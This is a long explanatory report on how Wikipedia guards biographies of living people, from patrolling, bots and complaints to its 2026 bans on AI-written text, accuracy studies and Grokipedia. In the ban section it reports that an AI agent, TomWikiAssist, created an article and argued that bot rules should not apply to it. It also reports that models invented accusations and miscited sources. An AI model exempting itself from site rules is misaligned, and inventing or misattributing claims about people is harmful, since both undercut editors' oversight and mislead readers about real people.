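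| Control | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Page protection | Administrators limit who can edit a page | Before publication |
| Edit filters | Software compares the edit with known patterns of abuse | Before publication |
| Pending changes | A reviewer accepts or rejects an edit by a new or unregistered editor | After saving, but before most readers see it |
| Anti-vandalism bots | A program undoes edits that look like vandalism | After publication, often within seconds |
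| Patrolling | Volunteers read recent changes and pages they follow | After publication, if someone looks |
| BLP noticeboard | Editors discuss a disputed statement | After publication |
| Email team | Volunteers answer complaints from subjects and others | After publication |
| Removal from the history | Administrators or a smaller group hide old versions | After publication |

Administrators are volunteers with extra powers, such as deleting pages and blocking accounts. The common forms of page protection stop new accounts from editing. One requires an account to have ten edits and be four days old, and a stricter one requires 500 edits and thirty days. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that editors considered changing these thresholds in August 2026. After a discussion among 74 people, they decided only to count the days from an account's first edit.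 Someone who wants to attack a page can therefore no longer register an account, leave it idle for a few days and then use it.

Edit filters detect edits such as a new account deleting most of a page or adding an insult from a list. Depending on the filter, the software may record the edit, warn the editor or refuse to save the change. Filters work well against crude vandalism, but they can't determine whether a politely worded sentence is true.

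With pending changes, most readers keep seeing the last accepted version until a reviewer has looked at the new one. Wales pressed for a system like this in January 2009, after vandals edited the articles on the American senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that they had died. English Wikipedia never adopted it for all biographies and uses it only on selected pages. German Wikipedia applies a similar review to articles generally. In both editions, reviewers mainly look for vandalism and obvious breaches of the rules, so an accepted edit has not necessarily been fact-checked.

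The best-known anti-vandalism bot on English Wikipedia was trained by machine learning on a large set of past edits that people had sorted into vandalism and good work. It scores new edits and undoes those that score above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold high because undoing an honest newcomer's work can drive that person away, so a good deal of vandalism gets past the bot and people have to catch it.

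Some volunteers watch the live list of recent changes, and many also keep a private watchlist of pages whose changes they follow. A head of state's article may have thousands of watchers, but a minor novelist's may have only a few, some of whom stopped editing years ago. Wikipedia hides the exact number from the public when a page has very few watchers, so that vandals can't use it to find neglected articles.

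Wikipedia has a separate deletion process for new articles about living people that have no sources. Editors can propose such an article for deletion, and an administrator can delete it after a week if nobody adds a reliable source. Pages that exist mainly to attack someone can be deleted immediately.

Many of these controls depend on administrators, and their number is falling. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia had 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low. English Wikipedia has around 7 million articles, or about 17,000 for each administrator. Serbian Wikipedia had 10 active administrators for over 704,000 articles, or about 70,000 each. Ordinary editors can remove a false sentence themselves, but they can't block anyone who keeps restoring it.

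### A false sentence on Valcombe's page

Suppose someone without an account adds two false claims to Valcombe's entry: "In 2010 Valcombe admitted copying the novel and returned the prize money."

Her page isn't protected or under pending changes. The sentence contains no insults and removes no text, so the filters let it through and it appears immediately. The bot gives it a low score because it reads like any other sentence in a biography.

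Twenty minutes later, a volunteer checking recent changes sees it. The volunteer has never heard of Valcombe but doesn't need to investigate, because the sentence is contentious, concerns a living person and has no source. The volunteer removes it and warns the editor who added it. If the sentence comes back, anyone can remove it again, and an administrator can protect the page or block the editor. The policy works well here because people can apply it without knowing whether the sentence is true.

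Suppose the sentence cites page 6 of a regional newspaper from March 2010, and the newspaper exists but the article does not. The volunteer, who has several hundred other edits to look at, sees a neutral sentence with a source and moves on. The policy still puts the burden of proof on the person who added the sentence, but that person appears to have met it. ChatGPT's false accusation against Jonathan Turley was convincing for much the same reason.

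Someone has to look for the article to discover the deception. If the newspaper's website has closed or is behind a paywall, the obvious place to look is the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps copies of web pages. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, cite a figure of more than 2.6 million archived news articles that Wikipedia links to, in 249 languages. They also report that *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* have begun limiting the Archive's access, largely because they fear that AI companies will use it to collect their articles. If more publishers do this, volunteers will find it harder to check old citations.

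In this example, Valcombe finds the sentence eight months later and complains. An editor searches the newspaper's own archive, finds nothing and removes the sentence. It could still survive in several places:

- in the page history, where anyone can read the old version unless an administrator hides it;
- on another Wikipedia page, such as the article on the Penhallow Prize, if an editor copied it there;
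- in another language edition, if someone translated the entry during those eight months;
- on websites that copy Wikipedia, and in any snapshot from that period;
- in a newspaper profile whose author relied on the Wikipedia entry.

A newspaper profile that repeats a sentence from Wikipedia is a particular problem, because an editor could later cite the profile in good faith to restore the sentence after it has been removed. The policy warns editors about this "circular reporting", but they can spot it only if they notice that the claim appeared on Wikipedia first.

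### How a subject asks for a change

Valcombe's simplest option is to write on the article's talk page, explain what is wrong and link to a published source. Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves because they have an interest in the result, but it doesn't treat every such edit as misconduct. Removing an unsourced accusation is much easier to defend than adding a flattering review.

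If nobody answers, she can go to Wikipedia's noticeboard for disputes about living people. The page, *Biographies of living persons/Noticeboard*, asks people to try the talk page first and to link to the disputed edit instead of repeating a defamatory claim. Editors there can look for sources and decide what the article should contain. They are volunteers, so a quick reply isn't guaranteed, and a bot archives discussions older than seven days.

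She may prefer to write privately, since a public complaint can draw attention to the claim. Wikipedia has an email address for this, and a team of experienced volunteers handles the messages in confidence. They can remove a false sentence that has no good source, explain the rules, or pass the matter to someone with greater powers. But they can't treat her email as a source, because readers can't check it. If she wrote that she was born in 1969, the volunteer might suggest that she put the date on her own website.

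Removing a sentence from an article doesn't remove it from the article's history. An administrator can hide an old version from the public but not from other administrators. In more serious cases, such as when someone posts a person's home address, a smaller group called oversighters can hide it from administrators too. Wikipedia's policy advises editors who find private information to remove it with a bland description of the edit, and not to mention that they are asking for it to be hidden, to avoid drawing attention to it.

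Valcombe could also ask Wikipedia to delete the whole article. Administrators can take the subject's wishes into account when editors are divided over deleting an article about a little-known person, but a public figure with plenty of independent coverage is unlikely to succeed.

A few subjects go to court. In August 2025, Portuguese courts ordered the removal of some information about one man from Portuguese and English Wikipedia, according to the essay on topics to avoid. Courts can also order the removal of material that later turns out to be lawful. In India, the Delhi High Court had an article about a lawsuit against the Wikimedia Foundation taken offline, but the Supreme Court later set the order aside.

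### The 2026 bans on AI-written text

These controls all depend on people having time to read what others add. By 2025, language models could produce well-written paragraphs with plausible citations much faster than volunteers could check them. That November, English Wikipedia adopted a short guideline against using models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline left other uses, such as adding paragraphs to existing articles, largely unaddressed.

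German Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule earlier, in a vote that ended on 15 February 2026. Its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban text that a language model has written or edited. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and that repeat offenders can face a permanent block. The vote fell three short of the two-thirds majority that some opponents argued such a large change should need.

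The German rule still allows people to use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to translate from other language editions if they check the whole translation, and to do research if they assess the results themselves. AI-generated images need prior discussion and can never substitute for a missing portrait.

English Wikipedia followed on 20 March. Its new guideline prohibits editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. They can ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They can also use one to translate articles from other language editions into English, under separate guidance. According to Quartz, they must know the source language well enough to do this.

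Quartz reports the result as 40 to 2. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, mentions only a discussion among more than 40 editors. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier give no count in their report on the change but describe a "SNOW-like consensus", Wikipedia slang for a result so one-sided that there is no point in continuing the discussion. Far fewer people took part than in the German vote. The exact figure matters less than it would in a German vote, because an editor normally closes a discussion on English Wikipedia by judging the arguments as well as the numbers.

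The main reason for the English ban was that AI text creates work for other editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an explanation that more and more of the reports to administrators were about language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". If someone used a model to write 100 articles in a day, each with ten citations, and a volunteer needed three minutes to check each citation, checking them all would take 50 hours. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, has spot-checked its trainees' citations since ChatGPT's launch to make sure the sources exist, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

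Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the English guideline, was also worried about AI agents, which can work without a person directing each step. In March 2026, editors blocked the account TomWikiAssist, which described itself as an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, report that this was the first block of a self-declared AI agent. The account, which a person had probably set up, had created a new article and argued that Wikipedia's rules for bots should not apply to it because an agent is more than a bot. Lebleu told Adair that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and do damage on a much larger scale than a person, even one using a language model.

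The exceptions carry some risk for biographies. A model asked to tidy Valcombe's entry could shorten "reported a former student's claim that the novel drew on" to "reported that the novel drew on", which is inaccurate because it drops the word "claim". The guideline cautions that a model can change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. 404 Media has also reported on AI translations that swapped sources, added unsourced sentences or included paragraphs based on unrelated material.

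Enforcing the bans is difficult because nobody can reliably prove that a model wrote a given sentence. Opponents of the German ban predicted endless arguments over suspected violations, and the rule itself calls for blocks only where the evidence is very clear. English Wikipedia already allowed administrators to delete obviously AI-generated pages without a long discussion, and Czarking0 and colleagues report that in August 2026 editors added more technical signs that can count as evidence. More than 200 volunteers have joined a project to find and clean up AI text. People who carefully edit a model's output may well go unnoticed, but they are also the least likely to leave invented citations in it.

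One objection to the bans is that they depend on how a sentence was written, while readers and the person it describes care mainly about whether it is true. A model's draft that an expert has checked line by line could be more accurate than a paragraph that an enthusiast wrote from memory. Some German opponents also felt that the ban left Wikipedia stuck in the past. The editors defend the bans mostly on practical grounds. They can't tell from a finished page whether anyone checked the model's draft, and too many people had not checked theirs.

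The Wikimedia Foundation supports more uses of AI than the German ban allows. Its strategy for 2025 to 2028 has the motto "Humans First", but includes AI as a tool for research, quality control, finding errors and fighting vandalism. In June 2025, the Foundation suspended a proposed trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after strong opposition from editors.

Finding errors is probably the most promising use of a model on pages about living people. A model could compare each sentence in a biography with its cited source and flag those that don't match. It could also flag the invented newspaper article in Valcombe's entry if it could search the newspaper's archive. Neither ban appears to prevent this if a person checks each result and makes the correction. Volunteers would get a list of suspect sentences on pages they might not otherwise open for years.

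## How accurate are Wikipedia's biographies, and what distorts them?

Nobody knows what share of the statements in Wikipedia's biographies of living people are false. To find out, researchers would have to draw a random sample of biographies, break each one into separate claims, and check those claims against documents and preferably with the subjects. No recent study appears to have done this. Most of the research is old, or covers scientific topics, politicians or the dead. It suggests that crude falsehoods usually disappear within minutes but plausible ones last much longer, especially on pages that few people read.

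### Comparisons with other reference works

The best-known comparison is from December 2005, the month Wikipedia adopted its policy on living people. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005) describes how the journal Nature sent experts pairs of articles on scientific subjects, one from Wikipedia and one from the Encyclopædia Britannica, without saying which was which. The experts returned 42 usable reviews. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article, according to The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005). These totals included omissions and misleading statements as well as plain mistakes.

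The article with the most errors was a biography. Michael Gordin, a historian of science, found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev and 8 in Britannica's. Some were small, such as calling Mendeleev the 14th child in the family instead of the 13th.

In March 2006, Encyclopædia Britannica published a long rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed*. It complained that Nature had sent some reviewers only extracts, including the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and had then counted missing material as errors. It also objected that Nature had not checked whether the reviewers were right. Nature replied that Britannica had failed to give details of its complaints when asked, and stood by its headline that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica on science.

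Britannica's objection to the extracts was reasonable, because hiding the source from reviewers stops them from favouring one encyclopaedia but doesn't help if they receive an incomplete article. Even by Nature's count, Wikipedia had about a third more errors than Britannica. The dispute is mostly of historical interest now, since editors have had twenty years to rewrite the articles.

For *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006), the historian Roy Rosenzweig compared 25 Wikipedia biographies of figures from American history with entries in other reference works. He found clear factual errors, most of them minor, in four of the Wikipedia biographies. With a sample that small, the true share of biographies with an error could have been anywhere from about 5% to 36%. One of those reference works, American National Biography, includes only people who have died, so the result is weak evidence about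 biographies of living people. Lucy Holman Rector (2008) got a worse result from nine historical articles, judging Wikipedia about 80% accurate and the other reference works about 95%.

Adam Brown's *Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists* (2011) is more relevant because many of its subjects were alive. Brown reviewed thousands of articles about American candidates, elections and officeholders. Where an article existed, it was almost always accurate, but omissions were very common, particularly on older and more obscure subjects. However, facts about political candidates are unusually easy to check because governments publish election results and terms of office. There is no official record of details such as which books influenced a novelist.

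More recently, Semnani, Burapacheep, Khatua and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for contradictions in English Wikipedia. Their paper, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts there contradict another fact on the site. If the entry for the invented novelist Nerys Valcombe said she was born in 1968 and the article on her prize said 1969, at least one page would be wrong. The method can't find an error that every page repeats, and the estimate covers all subjects, not only biographies. But the study shows that a model can find mistakes that volunteers miss because they read one page at a time.

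### How long false statements last

In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues estimated how many people saw damaged pages before someone repaired them. Editors fixed 42% of the damage so fast that probably no more than one reader saw it. A small part of the rest stayed up through thousands of views. Most of the damage was obvious, such as insults, nonsense or deleted text, which software has since become better at catching.

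Subtle falsehoods are more likely to survive. P. D. Magnus, a philosopher, tested this in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) by adding 36 plausible but invented claims to articles about dead philosophers. Editors caught between a third and a half of the claims within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest. He repeated the test fifteen years later and found similar results, despite the new filters and bots. The tests didn't cover pages about living people, where editors might well catch more because the sourcing rules are stricter. They also stopped after two days, so they can't show how long the remaining claims would have lasted.

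Some people invent entire articles. In *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied more than 20,000 articles that editors had identified as hoaxes. Editors caught most of them very quickly, but about one in a hundred lasted for more than a year. Participants shown a real article and a hoax side by side picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that also looked at evidence such as the author's editing record and the links from other pages was right 86% of the time. The study could include only hoaxes that somebody had found, so it may understate how long the most convincing ones last.

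### Articles without sources

Sourcing is much easier to measure, and it has improved a great deal. SunloungerFrog (2026), in *Unreferenced articles backlog drive*, reports that 314,663 English Wikipedia articles were tagged as having no sources in December 2010, the highest number on record. By early 2026 the number had fallen to about 39,000, and the share of all articles had fallen from 8.9% to 0.6%. The peak was partly due to a bot that had tagged some 110,000 articles at the end of 2009, so it reflected better record-keeping as well as bad sourcing.

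The figure of 39,000 excludes untagged articles that probably have no sources. Another bot now looks for these every day. In April 2026 the volunteers' project estimated that clearing everything would take 370 days at 153 articles a day, which implies a total of nearly 57,000 articles.

Very few of Wikipedia's biographies of living people (BLPs) are tagged as unsourced. In March 2026, the oldest entries in that category on Wikipedia's backlog page were 26 from that same month, so volunteers had cleared every earlier month and those 26 were probably the whole tagged backlog. Wikipedia's essay on the BLP problem counted more than 1,088,600 biographies of living people in 2024, about 16% of the English edition. In January 2010, about 50,000 such biographies had no source. Some administrators began deleting them in bulk, and the resulting argument led to the one-week deletion process for new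 unsourced biographies.

But an article leaves this list once it has one source. If Valcombe's entry cited only her publisher's catalogue, it would not count as unsourced, even though the former student's claim isn't in the catalogue. Wikipedia has a separate tag for biographies of living people that need more sources, and ten of the articles with that tag had carried it since January 2007.

### When the subject knows better

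In 2012, Philip Roth disputed Wikipedia's article on his novel *The Human Stain*. The main character, Coleman Silk, is a professor who hides his Black ancestry, and the article linked him to the critic Anatole Broyard, who had done the same. Roth said the book was inspired by something that happened to his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. When Roth's representative tried to remove the reference to Broyard, an administrator replied that an author was the greatest authority on their own work, but "we require secondary sources". Editors added Roth's account after he published an open letter.

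Editors defended the original text by saying that critics had compared Silk with Broyard and that the article had reported this as the critics' view. They were right that Roth's letter couldn't change what reviewers had written, but a reader who wants to know where the character came from cares more about Roth's answer. The article lacked that answer for a time because Roth had not yet published it anywhere that editors would accept.

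Letting subjects overrule published sources whenever they know more would be risky. Valcombe knows best whether she used her student's manuscript, but she also has the strongest reason to deny it. Trusting her on her year of birth is much safer, because she has little to gain by lying about it. Wikipedia draws roughly this distinction in its rule against unduly self-serving material.

### Rivals and paid editors

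The Wikipedia editor Qworty had made thousands of edits. In May 2013 Andrew Leonard revealed in Salon's *Revenge, ego and the corruption of Wikipedia* that the account belonged to an American novelist, who had used it to make other writers' pages less flattering and to improve his own. His targets included writers he had quarrelled with and one who had recently criticised Wikipedia in The New York Times. Editors blocked the account and reviewed its edits.

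Many of Qworty's edits were hard to recognise as attacks because they looked like ordinary maintenance. An editor who deletes unsourced praise from a novelist's page is following the rules, and others can see the motive only if they know who the editor is. If a rival cut two of Valcombe's three books from her entry on the grounds that nobody had cited a review, a volunteer checking recent changes would probably approve. Under the policy on living people, editors should not edit the biography of someone they are in a serious dispute with, but they can use invented names, so others often can't tell when someone breaks this rule.

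Some people pay others to make the changes. In 2013 editors banned the firm Wiki-PR, which had used many accounts to write and protect clients' articles. By 2020 it was operating as Status Labs, and The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) reported that editors had asked the Wikimedia Foundation to enforce its terms of use against the company. Since 2014 these terms have required paid editors to disclose who pays them. In 2015 editors blocked 381 accounts in another scheme, in which people asked for money to publish or protect articles about businesses and individuals.

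Jeffrey Epstein's emails show paid editing from the client's side in unusual detail. Epstein, a financier, was convicted in 2008 of soliciting a minor for prostitution and died in 2019. The Signpost (2026) describes how he hired people to play down the conviction on his Wikipedia page and then complained about the bills, which had started at $20,000 and grown by $10,000 at a time. His advisers told him the page was now "pretty tame". One edit removed him from the category for sex offenders, but another editor put him back, and editors eventually undid the other changes too.

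The delay may still have mattered, as The Signpost suggested in 2020 that the edits might have made the Massachusetts Institute of Technology less likely to refuse Epstein's donations. In another email, someone told Epstein that editors had effectively locked his page and that he first needed favourable mainstream press articles to cite. Wikipedia's sourcing rules offer little protection against this approach, because the citations would be real.

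Sanger (2026) argues in *I co-founded Wikipedia, but an anonymous mob runs the show* that nobody can know how many influential editors take money while most of them are anonymous. He cites a January 2026 report by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that a London public relations firm had been rewriting articles for governments and billionaires. Estimates of paid editing do depend almost entirely on the cases that are discovered. But anonymity also protects volunteers who write about governments that imprison their critics, and requiring real names would endanger some of them.

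### Errors that come back as evidence

In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added a false first name, "Wilhelm", to the ten real ones in his Wikipedia article. Several German news outlets copied it, and the tabloid Bild printed it on its front page. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name, someone cited a news article as proof. The prankster then explained the hoax to BILDblog, a site that monitors the German press, and the name was removed.

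People call this circular reporting "citogenesis", a word from the web comic xkcd. An editor can sometimes detect it by comparing dates. If "Wilhelm" first appeared in the article on a Sunday evening and in every newspaper on Monday, the newspapers probably copied it. The check is much harder when years have passed, when a journalist doesn't say where a fact came from, or when the claim began on a page in another language. English Wikipedia keeps a list of known cases, but nobody knows how many others have gone unnoticed.

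Citations can also fail if someone alters the archived copy of a source. Newspapers' web pages often disappear, so editors link to archived copies, and many used archive.today, a site with no connection to the Internet Archive. In January 2026, archive.today began using its visitors' browsers to overload a small blog with repeated requests. On 18 February, editors found that the operator had also altered some of the archived pages, replacing one of the operator's aliases with the blog owner's name (Mitchsavl (2026), in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*). A reader who followed a link to one of those pages would have had good reason to think that the original named the blogger.

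Two days later, after a discussion with more than 200 participants, English Wikipedia decided to stop using the site and remove all links to it. The Signpost reported that in the formal decision, editors cited the attack as a reason and said that Wikipedia shouldn't send readers to a site that hijacks their computers. Editors had to deal with more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages, according to TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack*.

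The main objection to removing the links was that some sources survive only on archive.today, so true statements would be left without a source readers could check. One editor also pointed out that the known alterations came from a single, unusual dispute. Others replied that they couldn't trust any of the copies once the operator had changed some to settle a personal quarrel. For biographies of living people, the argument for removal seems stronger, because editors who can't compare a copy with the original can't tell whether someone has swapped a name. No one has reported altered copies of news stories about people outside the dispute.

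### AI-written text

Language models add another source of error, despite the bans that the English and German editions adopted in 2026. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff ran detection software on articles created in August 2024. They set its false-positive rate to 1% on articles from before ChatGPT, and it flagged more than 5% of the new English articles. The flagged articles tended to be of lower quality, and some promoted a business or a person. There appears to be no similar count since the bans.

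Invented sources may be a smaller problem than real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. Wiki Education found that, of its trainees' articles that its detector flagged as AI-written, only about 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds had sentences citing real sources that didn't contain the information. If a model added that Valcombe grew up in Cornwall and cited a real review of *Nine Winters*, an editor would have to read the whole review to find that it never mentioned her childhood.

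### The charge of political slant

Larry Sanger, who helped start Wikipedia in 2001 and left the following year, has long argued that it favours a "globalist, academic, secular and progressive" view. Elon Musk has made similar complaints. Editors answer that the neutrality rules require articles to follow reliable sources, not to treat every side equally. Critics object to the choice of sources, because editors decide which publications count as reliable.

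Several studies support part of the charge. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu searched some 28,000 articles on American politics for phrases that one party's members of Congress used much more than the other's, such as "death tax" for a tax on inheritances. Early articles leaned towards the Democrats. The average moved closer to the centre over time, mostly because people added articles with a different slant and only slightly because editors revised old ones. In a 2018 study, they compared about 4,000 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Britannica and found that Wikipedia leaned further left. The difference was smallest for Wikipedia articles that editors had revised many times.

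For *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado used a language model to rate the sentiment of the text around public figures' names in Wikipedia articles. Right-leaning American politicians and journalists tended to appear in somewhat more negative sentences than left-leaning ones, but there was no such gap for members of the British Parliament. Rozado also found signs of the same pattern in OpenAI's models, though the models could have learned it from news reports as easily as from Wikipedia.

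Sentiment is an imperfect measure of bias. An accurate sentence about a politician's fraud conviction scores as negative, so a difference between two groups could come from how editors write, what the politicians did, or what newspapers chose to report. The lack of a gap in Britain makes a simple site-wide bias less likely, but it doesn't explain the American result.

Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza tested the complaint about sources in *Polarization and Reliability of News Sources in Wikipedia* by examining about 30 million citations. They found a moderate but consistent preference for liberal news outlets, even after accounting for each outlet's factual reliability. This complicates the editors' usual defence, since an article can represent its sources fairly and still lean the same way they do.

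There is also evidence that political disagreement among editors improves articles. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and James Evans estimated editors' politics from the articles they had worked on. Articles with a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning editors had higher quality ratings than those whose editors mostly agreed. The ratings came from Wikipedia's own scale, so they partly reflect what its community values.

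Together, the studies make it quite likely that English Wikipedia's coverage of American politics leans moderately left. They provide much less evidence about other countries, and almost none about the many nonpolitical biographies. Slant is probably worse on pages that few people edit. In Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026), the volunteer Britta Gustafson defends the site's rules but says that less popular articles don't get consistent attention. She has recently repaired bias and disinformation in articles about Balkan politicians, wealthy businessmen and people accused of sexual harassment, and often finds that someone has played down the negative information.

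### The ban on Larry Sanger

On 22 June 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned Sanger. He had already published nine proposals for reform, including one for a formal process for making rules. The Signpost quoted his complaint that an "unfair and anonymous oligarchy" governed the site. That June he asked editors to approve a group called WikiProject Intellectual Diversity, whose aims included expanding the range of sources that articles could use. While editors were discussing the request, he shared a link to the discussion with his roughly 90,000 followers on X and wrote that there were "lots opposed" and "also lots in favor".

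Editors accused Sanger of canvassing, which on Wikipedia means notifying people in order to influence the outcome of a discussion. They also cited an interview with an Indian podcast in which he had encouraged people who saw anti-Hindu bias on Wikipedia to join his project. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administrator who closed the case found "clear consensus" for a ban. The administrator gave canvassing as one reason, said that Sanger was not there to build the encyclopaedia, and added that many editors thought he had called for "outing", or revealing volunteers' identities. Some editors had suggested milder penalties, such as keeping him out of discussions about policy, but these didn't get enough support.

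Sanger rejects all of this. He told Bandler (2026), in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’*, that he only informed his followers and never asked them to take his side. He called the accusation of outing a "harmful lie". He said Wikipedia's most powerful volunteers should have to disclose their names, but nobody should expose them against their will. He also called the process a "kangaroo court" with no formal charges and no separation between prosecutor and judge.

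Discussions of this kind are supposed to stay open for at least 72 hours, but an administrator banned Sanger before that, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for ‘Canvassing’*. Someone lifted the ban, and another administrator restored it once the 72 hours were up. Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer administrator, told 404 Media that they had warned Sanger about similar behaviour two months before.

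The two sides largely agree on what Sanger posted but disagree on whether it broke the rules. His wording was fairly neutral, which supports his account. But Wikipedia's guideline also covers the choice of audience, and most people who follow a prominent critic of Wikipedia are likely to share his views. Some editors still thought the penalty was excessive. One argued in the comments on Bri and colleagues' report that a short block would have been enough, and that people were punishing Sanger for what he might do next. Another editor, however, had voted for the ban, believing that he was making credible threats against individual editors.

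Whether Wikipedia leans left doesn't settle whether editors were right to ban Sanger. Gustafson points out that nobody would have been banned just for proposing the project. Still, the ban removed a well-known advocate of wider sourcing from discussions where editors decide which publications count as reliable, which affects what they can write about every living person on the site.

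## Which other reference pages could serve, and what about people who have none?

Some other reference works with pages on living people pay editors to check entries before publication, but they cover far fewer people than Wikipedia, and most of their publishers don't let others reuse the text freely. The table compares six alternatives with Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by a language model.

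| Source | Who writes it | Check before publication | Living people | How a subject gets a correction | How often it changes | Does the licence allow training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopædia Britannica | Staff and invited experts | Yes, by editors | Yes, mainly the well known | Suggests a change, and an editor decides | Whenever editors revise a page | Not without permission |
| National biographical dictionaries | Named specialists | Yes, by editors | Mostly no | Rarely arises | New lives in batches, occasional revisions | Mostly not without permission |
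| Wikidata | Volunteers and bots | No | Yes | Edits the record or asks a volunteer | Constantly | Yes |
| Library name records | Cataloguers | Usually, by trained cataloguers | Yes, if they have published something | Writes to the library | When a new book or a query arrives | Often yes |
| Who's Who | The subject, on a form | Some, by editors | Yes, by invitation | Amends the entry | Every year | Not without permission |
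| A personal or staff page | The subject or an employer | No outside check | Yes | Changes it or asks the employer | When somebody remembers | Seldom stated |
| Grokipedia | The model Grok | Only by Grok | Yes | Sends a suggestion, and Grok decides | Irregularly | Depends on the article |

The last column covers only what each licence permits. Many developers argue that they can lawfully train on copyrighted text without a licence, and courts have not settled when the law allows it.

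### Edited encyclopaedias and dictionaries

Britannica pays somebody to deal with complaints. If the invented novelist Nerys Valcombe had an entry there with the wrong year of birth, she could send in the right one, and an editor could call her publisher and change the page the same day. But she probably wouldn't have an entry, because Britannica has just over 100,000 articles on all subjects, a small fraction of English Wikipedia's total. The company also guards its text, and in September 2025 it sued the AI search firm Perplexity for copying its articles.

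National biographical dictionaries have some of the most careful entries anywhere, but most of them leave out living people, including the Oxford Dictionary of National Biography and its American, Australian and Irish counterparts. Waiting until the subject has died lets an author read private papers and judge a whole career, and in English law nobody can libel the dead. A specialist might one day establish from Valcombe's letters whether she used her student's manuscript, but too late to help her. Norway's dictionary does include some living people.

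### Databases and library catalogues

Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, has records on more than ten million people, living and dead. Its bar for inclusion is lower than Wikipedia's. A person can have a record without an article, as long as serious public sources describe them or another record needs to refer to them. The licence waives all rights to the data, so anyone can train on it.

Wikidata handles conflicting facts fairly well. It can hold both 1968 and 1969 as Valcombe's year of birth, each with its source, and mark one as preferred. It is much worse at disputes like the one over Valcombe's novel. Bots also copied many of its statements from Wikipedia, so it is not always an independent check on Wikipedia.

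Library name records have a narrower purpose: cataloguers create them to distinguish authors who share a name. A record therefore gives the preferred form of the name, other forms, often a year of birth, and the source of each detail. This would help with errors of identity, like the one about the two Senator Grundys. The German national library's records are free for any use.

But a record of this kind is too short to describe anyone, and it is only as accurate as the cataloguer's source. If Valcombe's cataloguer took the year 1968 from her publisher's misprinted catalogue, other libraries would have copied it, and a developer who found the same year in five library catalogues might think that five people had checked it separately.

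### Pages that subjects write themselves

Editors of the British annual Who's Who choose whom to include and send each person a form to fill in. The entries are useful for dates, schools and job titles, but less so for anything the subject would rather leave out. Valcombe, for example, does not have to mention the student's claim in hers.

A personal website has the same weakness and no selection process, but Valcombe could quickly correct her year of birth there. Employers' pages fall somewhere in between, because employers have some interest in accuracy but usually more in looking good. These pages also go out of date when people change jobs. Wikipedia's limits on self-published material would also suit a developer.

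For most living authors, a developer could sensibly combine a library record to confirm which person is meant, the author's own page for dates and books, and edited sources for anything in dispute. Much of Wikipedia's appeal is that it provides a single finished description, which none of these sources does.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Its model, Grok, writes the articles, chooses the sources and decides on corrections. By mid-January 2026 the site had more than six million articles, according to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO). Many carry the label "fact-checked by Grok".

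In arguing for Grokipedia, Musk says that Wikipedia is politically biased and that a model can read far more than volunteers can. Tuquero (2025), in the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes his prediction that Grokipedia would "exceed Wikipedia by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles, research each subject on the rest of the public internet, fix mistakes and add context.

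The case for Grokipedia has some merit, because Wikipedia leans moderately left on American politics and its less popular pages are neglected. Grokipedia's rewriting also sometimes improves a page. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) gives the example of a Canadian actress whose career section on Wikipedia was a single sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia had a readable summary and a table.

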